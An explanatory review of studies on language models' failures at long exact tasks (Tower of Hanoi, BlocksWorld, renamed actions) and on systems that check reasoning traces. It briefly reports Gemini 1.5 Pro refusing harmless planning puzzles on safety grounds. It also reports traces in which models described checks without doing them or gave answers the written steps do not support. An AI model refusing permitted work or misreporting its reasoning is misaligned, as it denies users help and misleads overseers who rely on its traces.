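Here $r$ measures the noise per token, and $q$ is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the gamma function and the incomplete gamma function. For $q = 2$ the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$.

The table compares this formula with a constant error rate, both set to give 75% at seven disks. The values of $q$ are illustrative. Raju and Netrapalli fitted $q$ on a chained arithmetic task and got about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

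| Explanation | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 93% | 75% | 56% |
| Accumulating error, q = 2 | nearly 100% | 75% | 29% |
| Accumulating error, q = 14 | nearly 100% | 75% | under 1% |

The last row looks much like Claude's results. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it described the accuracy well in almost all cases. One good fit would be weak evidence, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked the models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution wouldn't help, and gave the models a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. The number of disks never changed, but accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew, so a longer list of moves was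 enough to cause the failure.

Raju and Netrapalli's account also weakens the Apple researchers' reply about temperature zero. In this account, the error arises before the model randomly chooses a token, so removing the randomness wouldn't prevent it. The temperature-zero runs are evidence against unlucky sampling, but not against errors that build up inside the model.

Raju and Netrapalli's account has two gaps. They infer the mechanism from accuracy curves and did not measure it inside the models. And an error that builds up along the list doesn't explain why Claude failed sooner with eight disks than with seven. Adding long numbers, the one task on which their formula failed completely, may offer a clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy there was erratic until the researchers made the model follow a fixed procedure, and they suspect it had been using different methods for numbers of different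 lengths. Claude may also have changed methods for larger puzzles.

### When the prompt supplies the plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a reasoning trace, even the best of the small open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to complete 15 turns without an error.

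With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would get through 69 turns before its chance of a perfect run fell to half. The real models' accuracy fell from turn to turn, partly because they were reading their own mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem.

With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be partly because the models no longer saw their earlier traces and worked out each turn afresh. A model that writes a single long trace still has all its earlier mistakes in its context, so the experiment doesn't show whether one mistake within a trace leads to more.

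The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four without writing out intermediate steps, whereas its reasoning counterpart R1 did more than 100. This is strong evidence that traces are useful for long execution. But a model can split the sum into parts because the order of the additions doesn't matter, whereas in Tower of Hanoi each move depends on the position left by the previous one.

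For Tower of Hanoi itself, the most striking result comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call to the model covered one move:

1. A program gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
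2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program throws away replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one reply is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

The voting is essential. Suppose that each reply is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If a reply needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of completing $s$ steps is

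$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

Meyerson and colleagues found error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model would have essentially no chance of completing a million moves correctly without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

In their tests of single moves, the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, while in the Apple study it rose steeply between five and eight disks. So a larger puzzle doesn't make the individual move harder for a model that has the strategy and an accurate record of the position. The models seem to fail because they have to keep track of everything in one long response. The 20-disk solution doesn't show that a model could do this by itself, since the surrounding program keeps track of what a trace would otherwise have to record.

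*LEAD* found that the same approach works less well for Checker Jumping. With the strategy in the prompt and one call per move, OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that appears in most of the answers. Many of the errors were copying errors, in which the model chose the right move but left one checker out of a long row of identical ones when it wrote down the new position, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

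The researchers improved the results by having the model continue for eight moves from several recent positions and taking a vote on those longer sequences. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80%. Each GPT-5.2 solution took over 43 million tokens.

A miscounted row of checkers is clearly a failure of execution. The distinction is less clear for Tower of Hanoi, because most of o4-mini's mistakes were wrong choices of move, even when it was given the strategy. Sinha and colleagues are probably right that much of the collapse in the Apple study was a failure of execution, but execution can require some reasoning, because a model following a general strategy still has to work out what the strategy requires in the current position.

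### Computer-checked proofs and the "fundamental barrier"

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. Mathematical results from 2026 make a broad version of that claim very hard to defend. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis, which many results in computer science assumed, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The refutation came with a proof that the proof-checking program Lean had verified, and researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*,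 whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

The models can't have copied this result from their training data, because nobody had found it before. Whatever stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet at eight disks did not prevent later models from solving a problem far harder than Tower of Hanoi. But the later models were much stronger, so their success is weak evidence of what the models of early 2025 were doing.

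The narrower finding, that a model's accuracy collapses when it has to write out a long exact solution in one attempt, could still hold for the new models on larger puzzles. Writing a proof is a different test from listing moves, because a laboratory can discard any number of failed proofs and publish the one that Lean accepts, while the Apple study counted every failed attempt. GPT-5.2 also miscounted checkers, even though it was a far stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

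The proofs are even weaker evidence about traces. Lean checked only the finished argument, not the text the model wrote before it. The proof could be correct even if that text contained invalid steps, abandoned ideas or an account that doesn't match what the model computed.

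## BlocksWorld with more blocks, renamed actions and newer models

Researchers have tested language models on BlocksWorld since 2022, longer than on any of the other three Apple puzzles. Later tests added hundreds of blocks or replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. The results show how much newer models have improved, and are also evidence of whether a model works from the rules in the prompt or relies on what it has read about a famous puzzle.

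### Easy plans and shortest plans

BlocksWorld has little practical use, but it is clear and simple. Slaney and Thiébaux report in *Blocks World* that planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s.

In the standard version, the table has room for any number of stacks. A hand that holds one block at a time can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from another block. Moving a block therefore takes two actions, which the Apple version counts as one move.

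One easy method is to put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. With n blocks, this takes at most n − 1 moves down and n − 1 moves back up, at two actions per move, so the plan has at most 4(n − 1) actions. A more careful solver leaves a block alone if it and everything under it are already in place. Any plan has to move each of the other blocks at least once, and the careful solver moves them at most twice, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

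*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard and traced the difficulty to deadlocks. Suppose A is on C, B is on D, and the goal is to swap A and B. Neither block can move to its new place until the other has left, so one of them has to wait on the table, which adds a move. In this example, it doesn't matter which one waits. In a large puzzle, deadlocks can overlap, and setting one block aside may break several of them, so the solver has to work out which blocks to set aside. Gupta and Nau also showed that when there are no deadlocks, a simple method that always takes the next step toward the goal finds the shortest plan.

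The Apple version allows only three stacks, so a solver with four or more blocks can't use the easy method of spreading them all out on the table. A block it sets aside may also bury another that it needs soon. A different short routine works for the Apple layouts, but a model has to find it. A model that fails with 30 blocks in the Apple version and another that solves 100 in the standard version have done different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) also limited the number of stacks, so its results need the same caution. It gave an agent built on OpenAI's o3 between three and six stack positions and up to 20 blocks, and the agent's performance declined as the problems became more complex.

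### PlanBench and renamed actions

In 2022, researchers at Arizona State University created PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its most widely used part has 600 BlocksWorld problems, which involve three to five blocks and take two to 16 actions to solve.

Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the logic of these problems and renames the actions and relations. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "on top of" becomes "craves". A block with nothing on it is a "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". The prompt states all the rules in the new words. In this example, B starts on top of C, and the goal is to put C on top of B:

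| Plain BlocksWorld | Mystery BlocksWorld |
|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | Feast B from C |
| Put down B | Succumb B |
| Pick up C | Attack C |
| Stack C on B | Overcome C from B |

A classical planner is a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules, so it treats the names as arbitrary labels. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in both versions in about a quarter of a second each. If a language model does worse after the renaming, the original names must have been helping it, because only the names changed.

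A drop in accuracy doesn't show how the original words helped, though. They might remind the model of BlocksWorld solutions in its training data, or their ordinary meaning might make the rules easier to follow, since a block with another on top is obviously hard to pick up. The new words also have their own meanings, which can affect the results. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on safety grounds. They also made a version with random strings for names, partly in case the original Mystery wording had leaked into training data.

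Their results are now dated, but they explain why the test became well known. Among models without reasoning training, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none reached 5% on the Mystery version. Even with a dictionary that translated every term back, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems, compared with about 35% of the plain ones, so recognizing the puzzle wasn't its only difficulty. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger plain problems, which had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions.

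In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) varied the proportion of names replaced by meaningless tokens. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, the same 40 small problems at each level. It solved 67.5% of them with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all. Forty problems are too few to establish the exact shape of the decline, and the margins of error for the first and last figures overlap slightly. But the shortest plans were identical throughout, so the problems themselves had not become harder. With renaming, the model wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow, but it never refused to answer.

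Reasoning training seems to reduce this dependence on names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, which lacks such training, solved 92% of plain problems but only 18% of renamed ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on both.

### Up to 477 blocks

Five blocks are too few to tell the strongest models apart. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026; originally titled *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new BlocksWorld problems with five to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a standard validator checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names, including those of the blocks, with random strings and ran the test again.

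| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 45) | Solved with random strings (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 29 | 29 |

With one attempt at each of 45 problems, a difference of three or four problems could be chance, so Gemini 3 Pro's better score on random strings probably means little. The larger differences are hard to attribute to chance. Renaming eliminated most of DeepSeek-R1's successes and nearly half of GPT-5's, but made little difference to the Gemini models.

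Two Gemini models also solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. This is less impressive than it sounds because a general-purpose planner has to search from the rules alone, while a short program that unstacks all the blocks and rebuilds would solve all of these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used that method, according to the thinking text that Corrêa and colleagues read.

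The language models wrote valid plans of more than 200 actions, but the study doesn't establish that any of them solved the 477-block problem. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the study for solutions to tasks with up to 477 blocks and for valid plans of up to 1,194 steps. However, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest test problem, and 1,194 is the length of the longest BlocksWorld plan found by LAMA, another classical planner.

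A 2026 update to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on PlanBench's Mystery problems, with three runs of 50 problems per model. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of them without outside help, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. A language model graded the answers against a reference plan, which is less reliable than using a validator. GPT-5.4's score varied by six points across three gradings of the same answers, far too little to explain the gap. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no thinking, since it averaged about 28% over four PlanBench tasks while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. The 33.3% is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do at its best.

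### Plans of the shortest possible length

Bohnet and colleagues asked whether a model could find the shortest plan as well as a valid one. They tested Gemini 3 Pro at its high thinking setting on problems in which only certain blocks, the goal blocks, had to end up in a particular place. In most of the tests, every goal block started in a different tower. The solver has to uncover each one, put the blocks above it on the table, and stack the goal blocks in order. If $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$, and there are $g$ goal blocks, the shortest plan takes

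$$C = \sum_b 2\,d(b) + 2(g-1)$$

actions. One of the smallest problems has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks lie on top of b3 and three on top of b16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. Unstacking everything first would take 90. Gemini found a plan with 22.

To do so, the model had to find which blocks were in the way. The prompt lists facts such as "b34 is on b3" in random order, mixed with facts about the other towers. The model had to find the block on b3, then the block on that one, and so on to the top.

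These problems contain no deadlocks, because the goal doesn't include the blocks in the way, so they can stay on the table. A formula can therefore give the length of the shortest plan. Gemini's success on these problems shows that it can trace the right towers and avoid wasted moves, but not that it can solve the NP-hard version.

The researchers made the problems harder in three ways. "High Towers" has 12 towers that grow from about ten blocks to about 1,000, with a single goal block to reach. "Harvest" keeps the towers at five to eight blocks and increases their number from four to 207, with one goal block in each. The "Grand Challenge" increases tower height, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks together. The table also includes results for a version of each problem reworded to describe a graph instead of blocks.

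| Test | Solved as blocks | Longest valid plan | Solved as a graph | Longest valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 13 of 48 | 619 actions | 14 of 48 | 989 actions |
| Harvest | 14 of 43 | 766 actions | 13 of 43 | 898 actions |
| Grand Challenge | 16 of 33 | 536 actions | 14 of 33 | 1,284 actions |

The success rates look low mainly because the tests include problems far larger than those at which the model starts to fail. In the Grand Challenge, Gemini solved the first 15 block problems, with plans of up to 422 actions, but only one of the remaining 18. The 619-action plan in High Towers came from a problem with roughly 3,700 blocks, although most were irrelevant to the goal.

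In the block versions of High Towers and the Grand Challenge, every valid plan was as short as possible, so Bohnet and colleagues are accurate there when they say the model tracks the shortest possible length with near-perfect precision. In Harvest, however, five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, and one took 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

They also describe a switch from perfect plans to complete failure. Some failures were drastic, such as a 16-action answer to a problem that needed 1,614. But at least ten of the 35 failed High Towers plans had exactly the right number of actions. A plan with a single wrong block name would also have the right length, and a pass-or-fail validator would still reject it. Length alone can't show how much of a plan was correct, but it suggests that some of these failures were slips in execution, like the miscounted checkers in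 *LEAD*.

### A general procedure or a famous puzzle?

In the 50-block problem, Gemini's thought summary refers to "the stack" above b3 and correctly lists its seven blocks. The shuffled facts never mention stacks, so Bohnet and colleagues suspected that the model was drawing on prior knowledge of BlocksWorld. They created the graph version to keep the model from using that knowledge. The table became a root node, the blocks became other nodes, and "on" became a link between two nodes. Instead of unstacking a block, the model had to detach a "leaf" from its "parent".

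Over the three tests, Gemini solved 43 of 124 problems as blocks and 41 as graphs. It failed some easy graph problems that it had solved as blocks, and solved some hard ones that it had failed as blocks. If knowledge of blocks and towers were essential, the graph score should have been much lower. But "root", "leaf", "parent" and "child" are standard terms for tree structures in computer science, so the researchers may have replaced one familiar setting with another.

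Familiarity can mean that a model has memorized plans or that it has learned a method. Memorized plans can't explain these results, since the problems were newly generated and many had hundreds of blocks. A learned method is much more plausible. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) notes that BlocksWorld often appears in planning tutorials. Training problems are also easy to produce. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues generated 9,132 of them with three to 12 blocks. They showed that training small models on failed attempts as well as correct solutions raised their success rate by 13 points. A large developer could do this on a much greater scale.

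Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified BlocksWorld from its structure, even when every name was a random string. A high score on the renamed version therefore doesn't prove that such a model worked from the rules alone. The model still has to match the meaningless names to the right actions, and GPT-4 could barely use such names even with a dictionary in the prompt.

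The same study also covered seven other planning puzzles. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight in its thinking text, including BlocksWorld, but never the other four. If recognition were the main reason for its success, renaming should have hurt it more on the puzzles it didn't recognize. But the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the four it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. This is good evidence that the model does more than recall a known puzzle. It isn't conclusive, since a model might recognize a puzzle without mentioning it in the text that outsiders can read, and all eight come from a published competition.

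The most likely explanation combines the two. Gemini has probably learned from BlocksWorld and similar puzzles how to work out what is in the way and clear it, and it can apply that procedure to fairly large new problems, but with limits. In a harder form of Harvest, each tower has two goal blocks, and the shortest plan moves some of them straight onto the new tower while clearing the way to others. Gemini solved 18 of the 50 problems but found the shortest plan for only five. Its other valid plans were about 20 to 45% longer than necessary, which Bohnet and colleagues attribute to a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

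They think Gemini carries out the procedure step by step, partly because the summaries of its trace list the blocks to clear in order. But the summaries leave out most of the trace, including how the model found each block among the shuffled facts.

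## Checking the steps in traces of deployed models

A simulator can check a list of moves exactly, but the trace of a deployed model is mostly loose prose, so a checker first has to extract moves or claims from it. Many of the errors arise during this extraction. Suppose a BlocksWorld trace contains the sentence "so red goes on blue, wait, no, yellow is still there". Someone has to decide where "there" is, and whether the model has made a move or only considered one. If they decide wrongly, the simulator will give an exact result for a step the model never took.

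### Move lists in Claude's traces

Shojaee and colleagues kept extraction simple by looking only for the complete lists of moves that their prompts had asked for. They used this procedure on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces for all four puzzles:

1. A program finds text that follows "moves =", and other bracketed lists that look like moves.
2. It strips out comments, converts the moves to a standard format and discards anything with the wrong structure.
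3. If the same list occurs several times in a trace, it keeps only the first copy.
4. It records the list's position as a fraction of the length of the trace.
5. The simulator plays out the list and reports whether it solves the puzzle and, if not, which move failed first.

On small puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then went on to write wrong ones, a pattern researchers call overthinking. In Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the share of correct solutions fell or fluctuated as the trace went on. With five to seven disks, it rose slightly. On medium-sized puzzles generally, Claude tended to write wrong solutions first and correct ones later. In Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions were correct at any point in the trace, and on the largest puzzles Claude often settled on an early wrong solution. Claude is therefore unlikely to have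 solved the large puzzles in its trace and then miscopied the solutions into its answers.

The third step of the procedure probably exaggerates overthinking. Tower of Hanoi has one obvious solution at each size. Once Claude has written it, the program ignores every repeat, so any list it records later is different and probably wrong. Suppose a trace contains the correct list, then a wrong one, then the correct list again. The program records a correct solution followed by a wrong one, although the trace ended with the correct list. For medium-sized puzzles, the step could exaggerate or understate overthinking, because the program also drops repeats of wrong lists. The early success with three disks also has a simple explanation, because the worked example in the prompt was the three-disk solution.

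The method checks only complete lists. Claude could describe the recursive method perfectly and then write a faulty list, and only the list would count. The method also can't determine when Claude found a solution, only when it wrote the solution out. In one River Crossing trace printed by the researchers, Claude starts by sending both actors across. This is legal because both agents are still on the starting bank, but Claude wrongly flags a broken rule, as the researchers' annotation notes. A mistake like this can send the search in the wrong direction, but the program wouldn't detect it because Claude had written only one crossing.

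### Graphs of claims

Extracting individual claims covers much more of the trace. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle and analysed traces from one of them, Tents. The player has to put a tent next to each tree. No two tents may touch, and numbers along the edge of the grid show how many tents go in each row and column.

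Their system splits a trace into sentences and uses pattern matching and a language model, GPT-5.2, to extract claims such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3". GPT-5.2 then removes claims that the surrounding text doesn't support. For each remaining claim, the smaller GPT-5-mini looks for earlier claims that imply it. The result is a graph with claims as points and inferences as arrows. The puzzle program then checks each claim it can against the rules and the solution. This check is mechanical, but itbuilds on a language model's work in identifying the claims and the inferences between them.

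The researchers checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, counting an inference as wrong if even one premise was missing. This accuracy is adequate for comparing whole traces, but not for following a long argument. If the errors were independent, a chain of ten inferences would be entirely correct only about 6% of the time. Trying six different extraction models changed the study's main measure by just 1.9%, which suggests the results are consistent across models, though the models could share the same mistakes.

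That measure, η, describes how concentrated the argument is. Every claim that rests on no earlier claim gets an equal amount of weight, and each claim passes its weight on in equal parts to the claims that follow from it. If $p(v)$ is the share of the total flow that passes through claim $v$, then

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v), \qquad \eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace and $|C^*|$ the number needed to state the solution. Suppose a trace has 64 claims and the solution needs four. If the flow is spread evenly over all 64, η is 0. If almost all of it passes evenly through just four claims, η is close to 1.

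Nothing in the formula depends on whether the claims are true, so η measures focus and not validity. Berdoz and colleagues show two traces in which Qwen3 235B, an open reasoning model, solved the same puzzle, once with a focused argument and once with a sprawling one. Among solved puzzles, traces with a larger share of true claims tended to have a higher η, but the correlation was only 0.33. (Its correlation with the number of tokens was close to zero.)

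The graph also gives the depth of the first error, which is the number of inferences leading to the earliest false claim. In failed traces, the first error came earlier and η was less than half as high as in successful ones. But the checker also flagged false claims in some traces of solved puzzles. Some of these may be extraction errors, and others may be ideas that the model later gave up.

### Following the state of the puzzle

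Whether a step is a mistake often depends on what came before it. Picking up a block is legal or illegal depending on where the other blocks are, and abandoning an approach is sensible only if the approach can't work. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) track the state that each trace has reached. They applied their system to thousands of traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. The traces were attempts at logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game (in which the player combines four numbers to make 24), and PlanBench problems, including plain and Mystery BlocksWorld.

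A language model labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming something, checking a result or rejecting an idea. It also translates the content into a fixed vocabulary, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. Ordinary software then builds a tree of the states that the model being studied has reached and compares each new step with the state before it.

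One PlanBench problem has a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, with blue and orange on the table. The goal is to put orange on red. Suppose a trace starts by picking up orange. ARBOR's software still has yellow recorded on top of orange, so it labels the step an "infeasible derivation". If the trace continues with "orange is clear, so this works", the software labels that a "false verdict". ARBOR labels every failing step, including those in attempts the model later abandons, whereas a simulator would stop at the first illegal move. To decide whether an abandoned attempt could still have worked, ARBOR runs a planner from the point where the model left off.

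Four researchers reviewed samples of the flagged steps. They confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions, the category that includes both errors in the example. For a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, they confirmed only 9%. ARBOR also found 80% of the confirmed errors. It probably finds a smaller share of all errors, because the pool contained only steps that at least one of the tested methods had flagged. The reviewers confirmed only 32% of the cases where ARBOR reported that the model had dropped an approach too soon.

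The labelling is again the weak point. The language model agreed with the reference labels on at least 89% of steps in each task, under a lenient standard that ignores some distinctions. For PlanBench, it extracted exactly the right facts and actions only about 80% of the time. The reference traces average about 390 steps, so an error rate of 11% would mean about 43 mislabelled steps per trace. One wrong label can corrupt the state that the software uses to check later steps. Li and colleagues developed the system on the same traces they used to measure its accuracy, so it may do worse on new ones. They tuned it to Qwen3 and caution that it would need retuning for other models.

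With those limits in mind, the results suggest that Qwen3-8B was poor at catching its own errors. On every task, its checks caught fewer than a third of the infeasible derivations. When it rechecked a result for no new reason, it changed its verdict less than 5% of the time. Traces with an infeasible derivation had nearly three times the odds of ending in a wrong answer as traces of the same length on the same task without one.

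ARBOR's results also suggest that overthinking usually does little harm to the answer. Most of the traces in which Qwen3-8B kept searching or checking after it had a complete correct solution still ended correctly, partly because a model can overthink in this way only if it has found the solution. But depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of the failed traces had contained a correct solution, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

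### Translating a trace into a formal language

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the whole trace into a small formal language. Each step lists the earlier steps it uses and is labelled as a computation, an assumption, a deduction or the conclusion. A computation might become `money = 2 * 15`, which a program can run.

To translate a trace, a language model first reads only the problem and writes down its facts and constraints. A second call then translates the trace itself. This order keeps the trace from influencing which constraints are written down. If a robot's path in the trace crosses a forbidden square, a model that had already read the trace might leave out the rule against entering that square, and the trace would pass.

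A program then checks the arithmetic, the references between steps and any constraint it can evaluate, and a language model judges the rest. The program's share varies widely between types of problem. On problems from the 2025 AIME, it handled 81% of the computation checks but only 11% of the constraint checks. On puzzles about family relationships, it handled less than 3% of each, so a language model made almost all the judgments.

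When the system finds an error, it reports the step to the original model, which can try again up to five times. With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, this raised the success rate on 300 robot-navigation tasks from 60% to 89%. A rival method, in which the model asks and answers its own verification questions, reached 70%. On the AIME, the success rate rose from 83% to 90%, or two more problems out of 30. These gains show that the feedback is useful, but not that each verdict is right, because a model may also improve just by trying again.

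Zhong and colleagues tested the verdicts separately on worked solutions to school mathematics problems in which the errors were already known. The system accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. The reliability of a verdict depends on how common errors are. If 100 out of 1,000 solutions were flawed, the system would reject about 90 of those, along with about 103 of the 900 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken. Only about 1% of the solutions it accepted would be flawed.

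The researchers had a language model rate each translation from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the original trace. The average rating was 7.72 when the final verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, too small a difference to help readers tell which translations to distrust.

VeryTrace also had an easier task than a checker of ordinary traces. Its AIME prompt told the model to write numbered steps, each as small as possible, and to list the premises and any changes to the variables. When a model reasons freely before answering, its trace gives a translator much less of this structure.

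### Traces that don't contain the count

All these systems are built on the assumption that the text contains reasoning to check and that the answer comes from it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found many traces where this isn't true. They gave models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the row length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627.

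They sampled stored traces from most of the reasoning models and classified all 697 that led to a wrong answer, with a language model's help. In 434 of them, or 62%, nobody could have derived the answer from the visible text. A separate classification by type of failure gives the following picture:

| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model named an answer before counting, or described checks without doing any | 104 |
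| It counted a list it was writing itself, not the items in the prompt | 247 |
| It made a slip in a genuine count or calculation | 151 |
| It recounted until it ran out of tokens, or its result never reached the answer | 195 |

The second row is a particular problem for step-by-step checks. A model may write out a numbered list and stop at a round number such as 100. Every step is correct, but the list no longer corresponds to the prompt. One model counted to 1,000 before it wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual string.

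Some correct answers also didn't follow from the written steps. Dai and Fan found 80 correct answers to problems above the model's capacity, and 30 of their traces contained no completed count. In one, a model with a capacity of 132 was given 198 items. It stopped its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. The model probably had some estimate of the total that it hadn't obtained by writing out a count, since guessing exactly 198 by luck is possible but would be surprising.

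Comparing thinking and non-thinking modes supports this. In 77 models with both modes, turning reasoning on left the median capacity unchanged. Written counting therefore did little for the typical model, although a few models gained or lost a lot of capacity.

The findings from the 30 traces may not generalize, for two reasons. Some of the texts were companies' summaries, which may have left out a count that the raw trace contained. Counting identical items may also be an unusually bad case for written reasoning, because a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show which "a" was the fortieth. Blocks and disks have names, so a model can tie each note to a particular object. When the researchers asked 13 models to track four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning let 12 of them handle longer series, typically more than four times as long.

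### From validity to faithfulness

A check may fail only because the extraction went wrong, as the error rates above show. Even a real error may not matter, because traces include exploration. A model that proposes an illegal move and then rejects it as illegal is reasoning well, but a checker that required every sentence to obey the rules would fail the whole trace. It is more useful to check whether the steps that lead to the answer are sound. ARBOR can identify those steps, which included infeasible derivations for most wrong answers but few correct ones.

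An error in a trace doesn't make the trace unfaithful, since it may accurately report a mistaken process. If the same mistake appears in the trace and the final plan, that is some evidence that the two are connected, but it doesn't prove that the trace produced the plan, since one internal error could have caused both.

A passed check is evidence that the extracted steps are valid, which is useful to anyone who wants to use the argument, but it doesn't show that the model relied on those steps. Li and colleagues similarly describe ARBOR's labels as definitions, not as ground truth about why a model reasons as it does.

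Suppose a model writes a correct tally of 198 items and answers 198. To test whether it relied on the tally, an experimenter could change the tally to end at 190 and let the model finish. If the model then answered 190, it used the text. If it still answered 198, the number came from somewhere else.

Dai and Fan ran a comparable test on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, while it was tracking swapped objects. They overwrote part of its internal state with the state from a different series of swaps. When the model had to answer immediately, its answers often shifted toward the other series. When it could reason first, it reread the swaps in its trace and overcame the change in 38 of 39 cases. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer, but it comes from one model and one simple task, and it doesn't show that every sentence in those traces was accurate.

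Such experiments still leave the problem of extracting the steps from the traces. Some researchers avoid it by training small models to write their traces in a formal language, so that a program can read every step directly.

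## Models trained on maze-search traces

A maze-solving program can log its search in a fixed format, one line per step, and another program can check every line. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to write such logs, called traces, before giving a path through the maze. The Arizona State University team posted the study in May 2025 and published an expanded version in 2026. They tested whether a correct path comes with a valid trace, and whether a model has to train on valid traces to benefit from them. In their best-known result, models trained on traces from the wrong mazes solved at least as many mazes as models trained on traces from the right ones.

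### How a search becomes a trace

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. In a maze, it gives each cell $n$ a score

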